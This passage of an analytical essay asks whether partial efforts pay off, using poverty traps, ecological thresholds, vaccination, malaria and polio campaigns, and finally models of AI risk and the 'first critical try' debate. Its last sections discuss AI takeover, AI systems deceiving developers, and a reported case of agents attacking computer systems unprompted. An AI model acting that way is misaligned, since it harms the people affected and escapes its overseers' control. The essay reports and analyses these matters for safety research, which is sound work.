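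The two sides disagree about what this test shows in the Bangladeshi data. Balboni and colleagues say it rejects the no-trap account both where cows are cheap and where they are expensive. Karlan and colleagues get that result when they sort households into ten groups of equal size, but not when they group them by equal ranges of wealth. They also find that households on either side of these new thresholds did not diverge in the long run. Because the result depends on how households are grouped, it is only weak evidence against the no-trap account.

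Balboni and colleagues now base their argument mainly on households' long-run paths. Households that a gift has lifted out of a trap should stay ahead of those that received no gift, whereas without a trap the gap should close. This is a better test than the curve, but in Bangladesh the waiting areas joined the programme after the first four years. The 11-year comparison therefore compares women who all received gifts, and it has the same weakness as the threshold.

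A narrowing gap between recipients and other households can also mislead, because the other households may be catching up. Barker, Karlan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia* that much of the advantage from a similar programme had disappeared after seven years. They attribute this mainly to rising living standards among households outside the programme, and the recipients had not fallen back.

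The broadest estimate so far comes from the economist Edward Jee, whose work Bandiera and colleagues summarise. Jee combined 27 randomized trials of cash and asset transfers, covering nearly 75,000 households in 17 countries, and fitted a model in which households differ in ability and can save towards a large purchase. In about half of the trials, returns rose with the amount invested. Across all the trials, 59% of households were below the threshold for their area, but only 25% were in a trap. The others below it could save their way across, or had such low returns that no single gift would have changed their prospects. These figures depend on the model, but the distinction between being below a threshold and being trapped there is useful for any claim about thresholds.

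### Goats without the training

Programmes like BRAC's combine several kinds of help because their designers believe that the parts need each other. Researchers can test that belief by handing out the parts separately, which is more direct than trying to find a threshold. Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues did this in Ghana for *Unpacking a Multi-Faceted Program to Build Sustainable Income for the Very Poor*. The full programme provided an asset, training, a weekly stipend for several months, health services and two years of regular visits, and half of the households also got a savings account. Some other villages received only one component. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, 164 households were offered the asset alone and 733 the savings service alone.

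Households given only the asset got four goats and no instruction. After three years, they still owned more goats than households that had received nothing, but they had fewer cows and their income was no higher. Their consumption looked higher until the researchers adjusted for their smaller families. The full programme did raise income, mostly through small businesses. Savings accounts alone helped people save, but in the published version, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) describe the gains as short-lived.

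Raising income may be an indivisible goal, since the estimated effect of goats alone on income was below zero two years after the gift. The evidence is weaker for other outcomes. On an index of asset values, the estimate was almost exactly zero, but with only 164 households the true effect could have been as high as 0.15 standard deviations. The trial therefore can't rule out that goats alone did as much for asset values as the full programme without savings accounts, which achieved 0.12. The researchers also added the goats-only group late, so they didn't survey these households before the gift.

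Results have differed in other countries. In Zambia, Botea, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied a national programme that raised consumption by 25% ten months after it paid out grants. Adding training and mentorship brought no further benefit. Karlan and colleagues mention a trial in which psychological and social support without a large cash grant did about as well as the full package. Whether part of an anti-poverty programme can work alone seems to depend on the part and the place, so a charity that cannot afford the whole package may still be able to help with a piece of it.

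### Thresholds in ecosystems

Ecologists have the same problem with averages, on a larger scale. Many environmental policies assume that an ecosystem is safe up to some level of pressure and changes sharply beyond it. In 2020, a team of ecologists tested whether such thresholds are visible in existing data. They collected 36 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of one kind of pressure, such as warming, fertilizer or fishing. These contained 4,601 measured impacts, each expressed as the logarithm of a ratio, such as plant growth on heated plots divided by growth on unheated ones.

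The ecologists reasoned that if thresholds are common, more ecosystems should cross them as a pressure rises. At moderate pressure only some will have crossed, so the ecosystems' responses should vary more and perhaps split into two groups.

| Pattern | Meta-analyses that showed it |
|---|---|
| Responses change as the pressure rises | 23 of 36 |
| The spread of responses changes | 8 of 36 |
| Responses split into two groups | 0 of 36 |

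Of the eight in the middle row, three showed a wider spread only at the most extreme pressures, and in two the spread shrank. The remaining three fit a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals, and fertilizer on microbial respiration. Elsewhere, damage usually grew gradually, with a great deal of variation around the trend.

The team also simulated data that contained thresholds, to see whether the tests would find them. The tests worked well on clean data, but modest random variation hid most thresholds. To see why, suppose that crossing a threshold changes an ecosystem's response by 1 unit, and that half of the ecosystems have crossed. If random variation has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of all responses grows from σ to √(σ² + 0.25). The distribution of responses has two separate peaks only if σ is below 0.5.

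| Random variation (σ) | Increase in spread when half have crossed | Two peaks? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 124% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 41% | No |
| 1 | 12% | No |
| 2 | 3% | No |

Real ecosystems are so noisy that even under the weakest pressures, the range of responses extended beyond fivefold changes. If the responses follow a bell curve around zero, that range corresponds to a σ of about 0.8. At that level of noise, a search for two peaks is hopeless and the spread grows by less than a fifth. The failure to find two groups in any of the 36 meta-analyses is therefore much weaker evidence against thresholds than it appears.

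Critics led by Steven Lade, who studies environmental change, replied that pooling cases with different thresholds blurs those thresholds. They are right, for the same reason that the average of a hundred villages with different thresholds is smooth. In the ecologists' own simulations, a threshold was much easier to detect in noisy data when every ecosystem had the same one. Someone who manages a single lake learns little from the pooled data about whether that lake has a threshold.

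But the pooled data do count against the idea of a general level of pressure below which ecosystems are safe. If thresholds vary as widely as the critics suggest, no single limit can protect every ecosystem. The ecologists add that belief in safe limits leads people to overlook the damage that small pressures do. For a government that regulates many lakes, the smooth average is the relevant benefit curve, because cutting pollution halfway to the target would save some lakes even if each has a sharp threshold.

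### What a convincing test would need

None of these studies randomly varied the amount of help or pressure around a suspected threshold. In Bangladesh, every woman was offered assets of about the same value, and most of the ecological studies compared one treatment with none. A better study would need several kinds of data, each to guard against a particular mistake.

| Data | Mistake that it prevents |
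|---|---|
| Random amounts on both sides of the suspected threshold | Crediting the amount with differences between people or places |
| Many cases close to the threshold | Drawing a curve through a gap in the data |
| Untreated cases in every area, for the whole length of the study | Taking local growth or decline for an effect of the threshold |
| Repeated measurements of the same household or lake | Averaging different thresholds into a smooth curve |
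| Counts of cows, carts or fish, and a rule for zeros chosen in advance | Creating or hiding a threshold through the choice of scale |
| The cost and return of smaller alternatives | Overlooking a useful way to divide the goal |

Randomly varying how much each woman receives would do the most to settle the Bangladeshi dispute. If BRAC drew lots within each village to decide which women got a cow and which got a cow and a cart, neither cow prices nor river erosion could explain a difference between the two groups. Researchers could raise the pressure on a lake in steps and then lower it, to see whether the lake changed abruptly and whether it recovered.

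Economists could start by examining the smaller alternatives, because a trap requires a gap in the range of investments open to a family. Karlan and colleagues point out that for a trap to exist, one cow must earn more than several smaller animals of the same total value, and no intermediate purchase can let a family work its way up. They know of no study that has measured the returns on all the investments available in one place. In the Bangladeshi villages, a chicken cost about 100 taka and a goat about 1,000. If nine goats earn as much as a cow, and one goat earns a ninth of that, a family can start with a single goat, and the price of a cow is not a threshold.

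## Disease campaigns that stopped short of eradication

Epidemiologists can often calculate a disease campaign's threshold in advance, while a charity that hands out cows has to guess where its threshold lies, if there is one. Disease campaigns also offer an unusually long record of partial delivery, because health ministries have often vaccinated only part of a population.

### The herd immunity threshold

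Suppose that when nobody is immune, each infected person passes a disease to R₀ others on average. If a random share v of the population has had a perfect vaccine, only 1 − v of those others can catch it, so each case leads to R₀(1 − v) new ones. An epidemic can grow only while that number is above 1. Setting it equal to 1 gives the herd immunity threshold:

v = 1 − 1/R₀

For a disease with R₀ = 5, the threshold is 80%. Above it outbreaks die out, which protects the other 20% as well.

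Someone who knew only this formula might think that 40% coverage, half of what is needed, would waste the vaccine. To check, let Z be the share of the whole population that catches the disease in one epidemic. By the end, each person has had on average R₀Z contacts that could have infected them, and the chance of having had none is e^(−R₀Z). Only unvaccinated people are at risk, so

Z = (1 − v)(1 − e^(−R₀Z))

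Lin, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*, use this standard equation to work out whom a vaccination campaign protects. For R₀ = 5 it gives these results:

| Coverage | Share of threshold coverage | People who catch the disease | Share of full benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 20% | 25% | 78% | 21% |
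| 40% | 50% | 56% | 43% |
| 60% | 75% | 32% | 68% |
| 70% | 88% | 17% | 82% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Coverage of 40%, half the threshold, brings 43% of the benefit, so the benefit is nearly proportional to coverage. Later doses do somewhat more good than earlier ones. Raising coverage from 70% to 80% spares 17% of the population from infection, whereas the first ten points spare about 10%. Benefits stop growing at the 80% threshold, with no jump there, because further doses prevent no more infections in this model.

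The pattern is similar for less contagious diseases. In an example from Lin and colleagues, R₀ is 1.2 and the threshold is about 17%. Vaccinating 10% of a population of 500,000 reduces infections from 157,000 to 65,000, so 60% of the threshold coverage brings 59% of the benefit.

*Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* points out that the formula for the herd immunity threshold holds only in the simplest models, and that the true threshold may be higher when people live in households. *Final-Size Solutions for SIRI Models with Vaccination* shows that an imperfect vaccine also raises the threshold. If each dose cuts a person's susceptibility by 90%, the threshold for R₀ = 5 rises from 80% to 89%. Early doses are still useful when the threshold is higher, because most of their benefit doesn't depend on herd immunity. At 40% coverage, infections fall by 43 percentage points, and vaccinated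 people who would otherwise have fallen ill account for about 40 of those points.

The spread of a disease has a threshold at which an epidemic starts to shrink, but preventing infections is still a divisible goal.

### What only eradication can buy

Part of what a vaccination campaign can achieve depends on finishing it. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, separates three aims. Control keeps a disease below the level it would otherwise reach, elimination stops it from causing epidemics in one area, and eradication eliminates it everywhere. A country that has eliminated a disease can stop vaccinating only once the disease is eradicated, because until then travellers can bring it back.

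Barrett imagines a disease so tightly controlled that slightly more vaccination would eradicate it. The extra vaccination would raise costs for a while and prevent only a few more infections, but afterwards nobody would need the vaccine again. Barrett calls the saving on all future vaccination a "dividend". Holding a disease just short of eradication forgoes that dividend while paying nearly the full cost every year. Barrett and Hoel (2007) derive the same result from a dynamic model in *Optimal disease eradication*. When eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a high rate.

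A high vaccination rate still does good if the campaign never eradicates the disease. People whom the vaccine protects at 70% coverage are just as safe either way. Barrett and Hoel argue only that a better option exists, and their result assumes that eradication is feasible, which the people running a campaign may not know.

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. In 1967 it still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in developing countries. Over the next ten years or so, international donors spent about $100 million on eradicating it, roughly a third of the total cost, and the countries where smallpox was still spreading paid the rest. Barrett puts the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, that has a present value of $45 billion, or 450 times what the donors spent and about 150 times the total cost.

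According to *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, industrialised countries gained about $350 million a year from no longer having to vaccinate, roughly a quarter of Barrett's total. Most of these countries had already eliminated smallpox at home, but they could not make this saving until the last case anywhere was gone. Much of the remaining benefit was avoided illness and death in poorer countries, which began as soon as each country controlled its own outbreaks.

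If a share w of the benefit depends on completion and the rest grows in proportion to delivery, the benefit curve is

V(q) = (1 − w) · q for q below 1, and V(1) = 1

| Share of smallpox infections prevented | Benefit to the world (w = 26%) | Benefit if everything depends on completion (w = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 0% |
| 90% | 67% | 0% |
| 99% | 73% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 26% is a rough estimate. It would be higher if it included what poorer countries saved on vaccination, and lower if each life were valued more highly.

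The split also differs between countries. The United States saved about $150 million a year from smallpox eradication, nearly all of it by ending vaccination and the harm from its side effects, so its benefit curve looked much like the last column. India gained about as much, but mainly through avoided infections. Eradication was therefore close to an all-or-nothing goal for the United States but not for India.

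This suggests testing any goal that people call indivisible by listing its benefits and asking which would be missing if the work stopped at 90%. The answer affects how much risk is worth taking. Even if only the $350 million a year had depended on success, it would have been worth about $12 billion in total, so a $300 million campaign would have been a good investment with just a 3% chance of success.

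### What the malaria programme left behind

A partial gain is worth much less if it disappears when the effort ends. The Global Malaria Eradication Programme, which the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in 1955, is the largest test of whether partial gains last.

The Global Malaria Eradication Programme relied on spraying the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that its planners expected four or five years of spraying and three years of follow-up to be enough. The planners discouraged local changes to the plan and saw little need for more research, although nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. The United States had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, but stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 WHO's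 member states accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should aim to control it.

*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) collects reports of what happened when malaria returned, in this programme and others. The last column below shows how much of the original reduction each place lost, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Place | Before | Lowest level | After malaria returned | Share of the reduction lost |
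|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | about 100 million cases a year (early 20th century) | about 100,000 (1965) | 6 million (1976) | 6% |
| Sri Lanka | 2.8 million cases (1946) | 17 (1963) | 538,000 (1969) | 19% |
| Zanzibar | 76% of people infected (1957) | under 5% (1967) | 54% on the main island (1973) | about 70% |
| Garki, Nigeria | about 50% infected | under 5% | about 50% | nearly all |

Counting methods varied, so only the large differences are meaningful. At the peak of its resurgence, India had far more cases than in 1965 but far fewer than earlier in the century. Zanzibar lost most of its gains within six years.

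Even in Garki there were temporary gains. A programme that cuts malaria by 90% for ten years prevents nine years' worth of cases, even if malaria then returns to its old level. A partial campaign could do net harm if people lost their immunity while malaria was rare and then suffered more from it than before the campaign, but Cohen and colleagues call such an overshoot hypothetical.

Gains faded because spraying suppresses transmission without changing the climate, the breeding sites or the houses that let mosquitoes in. R₀ is therefore unchanged, and malaria rises back towards its old level when spraying stops. Gains from vaccination last longer, since a vaccinated child may stay immune for life, but every newborn is susceptible. The laptops in the earlier example would keep working without any further campaign. So a second test for a partial gain is whether it would last if the effort stopped,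 and if not, what it would cost to maintain.

### Countries that kept their gains

Many countries that eliminated malaria have kept it away. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) compared 50 countries that had eliminated malaria with 49 that had tried and failed. Malaria later resurged in 36 of the 49 that failed but in only four of the 50 that succeeded, and two of those four have since eliminated it again.

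Sri Lanka got down to six locally acquired malaria cases and then lost much of its gains, while countries that reached zero nearly always stayed there. On its face, this is strong evidence that eliminating the last few cases matters enormously. If so, the benefit curve for lasting freedom from malaria would rise steeply at the end.

Countries that eliminated malaria still had mosquitoes capable of spreading it, and travellers kept bringing it back. Yet 30 such countries recorded only 4,993 local cases alongside 249,250 imported ones. The standard theory of malaria did not predict so few local cases. Smith and colleagues estimate that the potential for transmission had fallen at least fiftyfold since before elimination.

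Elimination itself may have caused part of this fall. When cases are rare, a health service can treat each one and stop any outbreak. People without immunity usually develop a fever when infected, so fewer infections go unnoticed. But the countries that eliminated malaria were also richer and had less of it to begin with. Better houses and growing cities may have driven malaria out and then kept it out. If so, a poor country that struggled to reach zero could not expect the same stability.

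Smith and colleagues found that wealth and earlier malaria levels at best partly predicted where the disease returned. Reaching zero may therefore have its own effect on whether malaria returns, but the finding doesn't show how large that effect is. Falling short isn't always followed by a resurgence either, since they found no record of one in 13 of the 49 countries that failed to eliminate malaria. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* argues that gains can last without elimination if a country has greatly reduced its mosquitoes or improved access to treatment, and keeps those measures going.

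### Why malaria returned, and how anyone knows

Cohen and colleagues found 75 resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. They recorded every cause other writers had suggested, often several for one resurgence.

| Suggested cause | Resurgences |
|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 of 75 |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 of 75 |
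| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 of 75 |

A shortage of money was cited in about half of the cases. Success could cause the shortage. In Thailand, donors phased out their support in 1970, after the share of blood tests that found malaria had fallen to 1.7%. Six years later, the share had risen to 8%.

The evidence behind these explanations is thin, since only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with a detailed argument or analysis. Staff of a national programme may also be reluctant to blame their own work. Among the 45 better-supported claims, weaker programmes were still the most common explanation, at 60%.

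Cohen and colleagues found their cases by searching for papers that mentioned malaria together with words such as "resurgence". A country where spraying stopped and malaria didn't return would have been hard to find this way, so the review can't be used to estimate how often malaria returns after a programme weakens. Researchers would need a list of programmes that weakened, whether or not malaria returned.

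It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. In Azerbaijan in the early 1990s, war interrupted malaria control and drove refugees from their homes, and either could have caused an outbreak. Malaria in India declined over the long term, but economic development might have reduced it without any spraying.

Seventeen resurgences followed a deliberate decision to stop, often because a pilot project had reached its planned end. War or bankruptcy did not end these projects, so it is less likely that something other than the stop brought malaria back. Malaria soon returned to its old level in Garki, and it did so within three years in Pare and Taveta, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. In Madagascar and Uganda, malaria rose when spraying stopped and fell when it resumed. For spraying not to be the cause, something else would have had to change at the right time twice.

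The very high return on smallpox eradication is a poor guide to what the next campaign should expect, because smallpox is the only human disease that a campaign has eradicated. The campaign's leaders recalled that it only narrowly succeeded, often thanks to lucky political events. A failed campaign can also harm later ones. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in a history of smallpox eradication, describes how donors disappointed by the malaria campaign gave the smallpox campaign only token help for years.

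### Polio in 2026

In 2004, when Barrett was writing, the campaign against polio expected to reach zero cases in about a year, but wild polio is still endemic in two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan. The world had recorded 48 cases of wild polio in 2026 by late October, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Afghanistan had 42 of them, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan reported its sixth case of the year in early October, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026).

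Polio vaccination has already delivered most of its divisible benefit. Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025, compared with an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). Eradication could reduce paralysis there only slightly further. The remaining benefit is mostly the dividend from eradication, and governments must keep paying for vaccination until it arrives. Pakistan has run four large campaigns in 2026, reaching more than 45 million children.

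The economic benefit of eradicating polio may be smaller than it once seemed. Barrett cited an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year if it stopped vaccinating against polio. But the oral vaccine contains live virus that occasionally regains the ability to paralyse people and spread. To end polio completely, governments therefore have to stop using the oral vaccine, and many may switch to an injected one instead of giving up vaccination. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* cites an early forecast that eradication would bring net benefits of $40 to $50 billion between 2010 and 2029. A 2015 analysis put the figure at about $16 billion between 2013 and 2052. The two estimates use different prices and periods, but the later one is much lower despite covering twice as many years.

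Polio's partial gains also fail the persistence test. After leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano suspended vaccination in the early 2000s, the virus spread to countries that had been free of it. Afghan officials blame this year's rise in cases on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Eradication is a weakest-link goal because whichever place does least can set back the whole effort.

This is why the cost of each case prevented can be misleading. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* considers a year when doctors had diagnosed 27 cases of wild polio and eradication would cost about $0.5 billion a year, or some $18 million per case. The money would also prevent the thousands of cases that would occur if vaccination lapsed, and it would create a chance of the dividend from eradication. The fair comparison is between the cost of eradicating polio and the cost of holding it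 at a low level indefinitely.

Researchers compared polio eradication with control after officials debated in late 2006 whether to settle for control. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* recounts that they found eradication better for both health and budgets than control with the oral vaccine, provided that it was feasible in a reasonable time. Many people doubted then that India could ever stop transmission, and it has since done so. But 20 years have passed without eradication, and at Barrett's 3% discount rate, a dividend that arrives 20 years late loses 45% of its value. Campaign costs have also continued.

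In July 2026, when Pakistan had reported only three cases, WHO called the next six to twelve months critical for ending polio there (Ahmed, 2026, *WHO sees 'historic opportunity' to end polio in Pakistan*). Governments that gave up on eradication now could keep nearly all of the reduction in paralysis, but only while they continued vaccinating.

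## What models of AI risk assume about partial safety work

Claims about the value of partial AI safety work rest mainly on theory, because the catastrophe that most worries researchers has not happened. By contrast, historians can check what a malaria campaign left behind when it ended early. The two objectives that matter most here are solving alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and pausing the development of more capable systems for long enough to solve it.

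### Hazard and safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan published several related models of AI risk in November 2026. The main one, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out, treats an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · (speed at which F rises)] · e^(−S)

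F is the capability of the most advanced AI. It runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. h(F) is the danger of operating a system with capability F, which lasts as long as the system is in use, and k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which research adds to each month. The factor e^(−S) scales down both dangers, so they halve whenever S rises by 0.69.

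Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11% here. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because e^(−1.386) is 0.25.

In the calibration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a lab that devotes a twentieth of its computing power to safety adds 0.086 to S each month. A year of research at that rate adds about 1.03 to S and multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

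Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk. If researchers first spend a year on safety while capability stands still, the cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.493 and the risk falls to 39%. If they spend only half a year, S rises by 0.52, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.827 and the risk is 56%. The first six months bring 19 of the year's 36 percentage points, so half the work brings about half the gain. (Existing systems are also slightly dangerous during the wait, which raises the 39% to 40%. The calculations below leave this out.)

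The same steady research looks quite different to people who start from other estimates of the risk:

| Research before development resumes | Risk if it starts at 25% | Risk if it starts at 75% | Risk if it starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 99% |
| 6 months | 16% | 56% | 94% |
| 12 months | 10% | 39% | 81% |
| 24 months | 4% | 16% | 44% |
| 36 months | 1% | 6% | 19% |

In the last column, the first six months lower the risk by five points, while the second year lowers it by more than 36. When the cumulative hazard is far above 1, catastrophe remains likely even after research halves the hazard. A month of work lowers the risk most when it is about 63%. A pessimist can therefore think a short burst of safety work is nearly useless without believing in any threshold.

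Estimates of the starting risk vary this widely. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency recently cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

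### Where the divisibility comes from

The drop in risk from 75% to 40% after a year of research is an assumption of Gan's model, not a result. Both figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where a group of forecasters offered them "for the sake of example". The 40% was their guess about a system of regulation in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated this system as equivalent to a 12-month pause, then chose the monthly yield of research that would make such a pause produce a 40% risk.

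The half-year figure therefore adds only an assumption about the path between two guesses. Safety work is divisible in the model because research is assumed to add the same amount to S every month. The exponential adds little to that assumption, because Gan measures knowledge by the protection it provides, so S is by definition whatever reduces the hazard to e^(−S) of its former level. If S stayed at zero for 11 months and jumped to 1.03 in the twelfth, the formula would still hold and a year of work would still reduce the risk to about 40%, but six months of work would achieve nothing.

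*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) likewise describes its numerical results as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk, and states that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard". In that scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying AI. This partial measure also works because knowledge builds up steadily in the model.

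The answers also depend heavily on the yield. Gan varied it while keeping the underlying dangers of AI fixed:

| Yield of safety research, relative to the baseline | Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 6% |

Every row assumes that research progress accumulates steadily, so the table shows how much depends on the speed of research but not whether an unfinished research programme is useful.

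### The first attempt that matters

Yudkowsky's best-known argument treats alignment much more like a bridge. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, which *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers can survive the failures of weak AI systems and learn from them.
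2. At some point they will build a system that could take over the world if it tried.
3. They will have tested their alignment methods only on systems that could not.
4. If the methods fail under the new conditions, nobody will be left to correct them.

An alignment method that almost works on the first such system would then have the same result as one that does not work at all. Yudkowsky argues that alignment is difficult because people will not get to retry, not that it would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

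Space probes have a similar problem, since engineers cannot bring one back for repairs. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), one commenter gives the example of Mars Observer, a probe in which vapour built up for 11 months without any sensor detecting it, so nobody knew about the problem until it was too late to fix.

Safety work can still be divisible when there is no second chance. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical first try, because someone who swallows a deadly poison won't learn from the mistake. Few people worry about it, because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. A first attempt at superintelligence would be similar if earlier research had made failure unlikely, and each piece of that research might have reduced the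 risk a little.

Partial work is therefore worthless only if failure also remains almost certain until the work is nearly complete. Yudkowsky supports this premise in his list by arguing that developers do their alignment work where failure is safe, but the results must carry over to systems for which it is not. A method could pass every available test and still depend on something that stops being true once an AI is powerful enough to take over.

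### What people can learn beforehand

The strongest replies accept that some failures would be permanent but dispute how much people will know before one could happen. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, expects developers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. In the same discussion, Sam Marks adds that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and study the problem. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes succeed at complicated things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, usually because they have practised on similar tasks with less at stake.

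Developers have already had warnings of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, causing minimal economic damage. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cites the incident as one of two reasons he now wants to slow down. So a survivable failure helped change at least one important developer's mind, although developers would still need to learn much more to prevent the failure in a far more capable system.

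Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the question is whether people can learn enough beforehand, not whether they can learn anything. One of them compares Yudkowsky's critics to someone whose friend asks, "Will I sell enough paintings to cover the rent?" and who answers that selling paintings brings in money. This is a fair complaint about some of the critics, but rent is a fixed sum that a tenant either has or does not have. The comparison assumes that alignment likewise requires a fixed amount of knowledge, which is what the two sides disagree about.

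A different reply is that partly aligned systems could help to finish the work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a chain in which people align an AI about as capable as themselves, and that AI builds a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust. No step is much harder than the one before. But errors can build up. If each system has a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals, all ten steps in a chain of ten succeed only about 60% of the time, unless somebody can detect and correct a bad step.

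A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that if a type of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it in systems too weak to do much harm. If it appears late, they can use the earlier systems, which still lack it, to do much of the remaining safety research. This argument is good but incomplete, because what researchers learn from an early form of misalignment may not apply to a later one, and late misalignment may appear too suddenly for anyone to use the time before it.

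Gradual AI progress does not settle whether the goal is indivisible either. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), Collier argued that if AI improves continuously, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the goal concerns the first system able to take over. People may learn something useful from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they still have to get the stronger one right.

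Carlsmith suggests trying to prevent that situation. If other AI systems, strong defences and human institutions always held enough power between them, no single AI could take over, and one badly aligned system would not be fatal. Carlsmith thinks this is worth working towards but considers it harder to stop a group of AIs from being able to take over together, since people may need some AIs to restrain others. Success would make alignment more divisible, because the world could survive and correct some mistakes.

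### Knowledge that does not carry over

Much of this dispute is about how well knowledge transfers from weak systems to strong ones, which the hazard model can represent. Gan considers a version in which safety knowledge loses value as capability rises. If only a share r of a year's research still applies when AI becomes dangerous, that research multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.03r) instead of e^(−1.03).

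| Share of a year's research that carries over | Risk, starting from 75% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 39% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 0% | 75% |

Early safety work can be almost worthless if it transfers poorly to later systems, even when there is no minimum amount of work needed for it to help. This is more like the school's laptop order than the bridge, because whatever does carry over is useful, even if most of the early work isn't. The remedy is to do more of the work later, on systems closer to the dangerous ones.

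Many people who favour slowing down make this point about timing. Amodei says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like learning human psychology from bacteria. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most useful late in the process, when the risks are greater and AIs can help with alignment.

Gan's calculations support this only under certain conditions. If old knowledge keeps its full value, a 12-month pause works best at the start of development, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If research productivity triples and half the old knowledge also fades, the best time to start the pause is about nine months into an 18-month period of development. The pause then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. But waiting is risky, because a catastrophe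 could happen before the pause begins.

### A threshold in capability is not a threshold in safety work

AI could become dangerous suddenly. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to piling up uranium. As long as each neutron in the pile produces less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. A little more uranium raises the number above one, and the reaction grows exponentially. They think AI may have such thresholds too, for example when it becomes able to build better AI.

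That would be a threshold in F, whereas an indivisible alignment goal requires a threshold in the value of S. Either can exist without the other. For example, if a flood reaches a town all at once but nobody knows how high it will be, each extra foot of embankment protects the town from more of the possible floods. An embankment with one large gap, however, keeps none of the water out even when the river rises slowly over several weeks.

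Yudkowsky and Soares say that their conclusion doesn't depend on a capability threshold. Thresholds matter to them because people may have less time than they think. A sudden jump in capability is therefore a reason to start safety work early. But whether AI progress is sudden or smooth doesn't show whether doing only half of that work would be useful.

### How long a pause should last

In the September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei's later proposals and says making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown".

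If safety research reduces risk steadily, both of them could be right. From a starting risk of 75%, one year of research lowers the risk to 39% and two years lower it to 16%. Either is a great reduction, but reaching 5% takes more than three years. They may differ only in how much risk they would accept. But Lifland also denies that researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI, and that knowledge sounds more like an indivisible goal.

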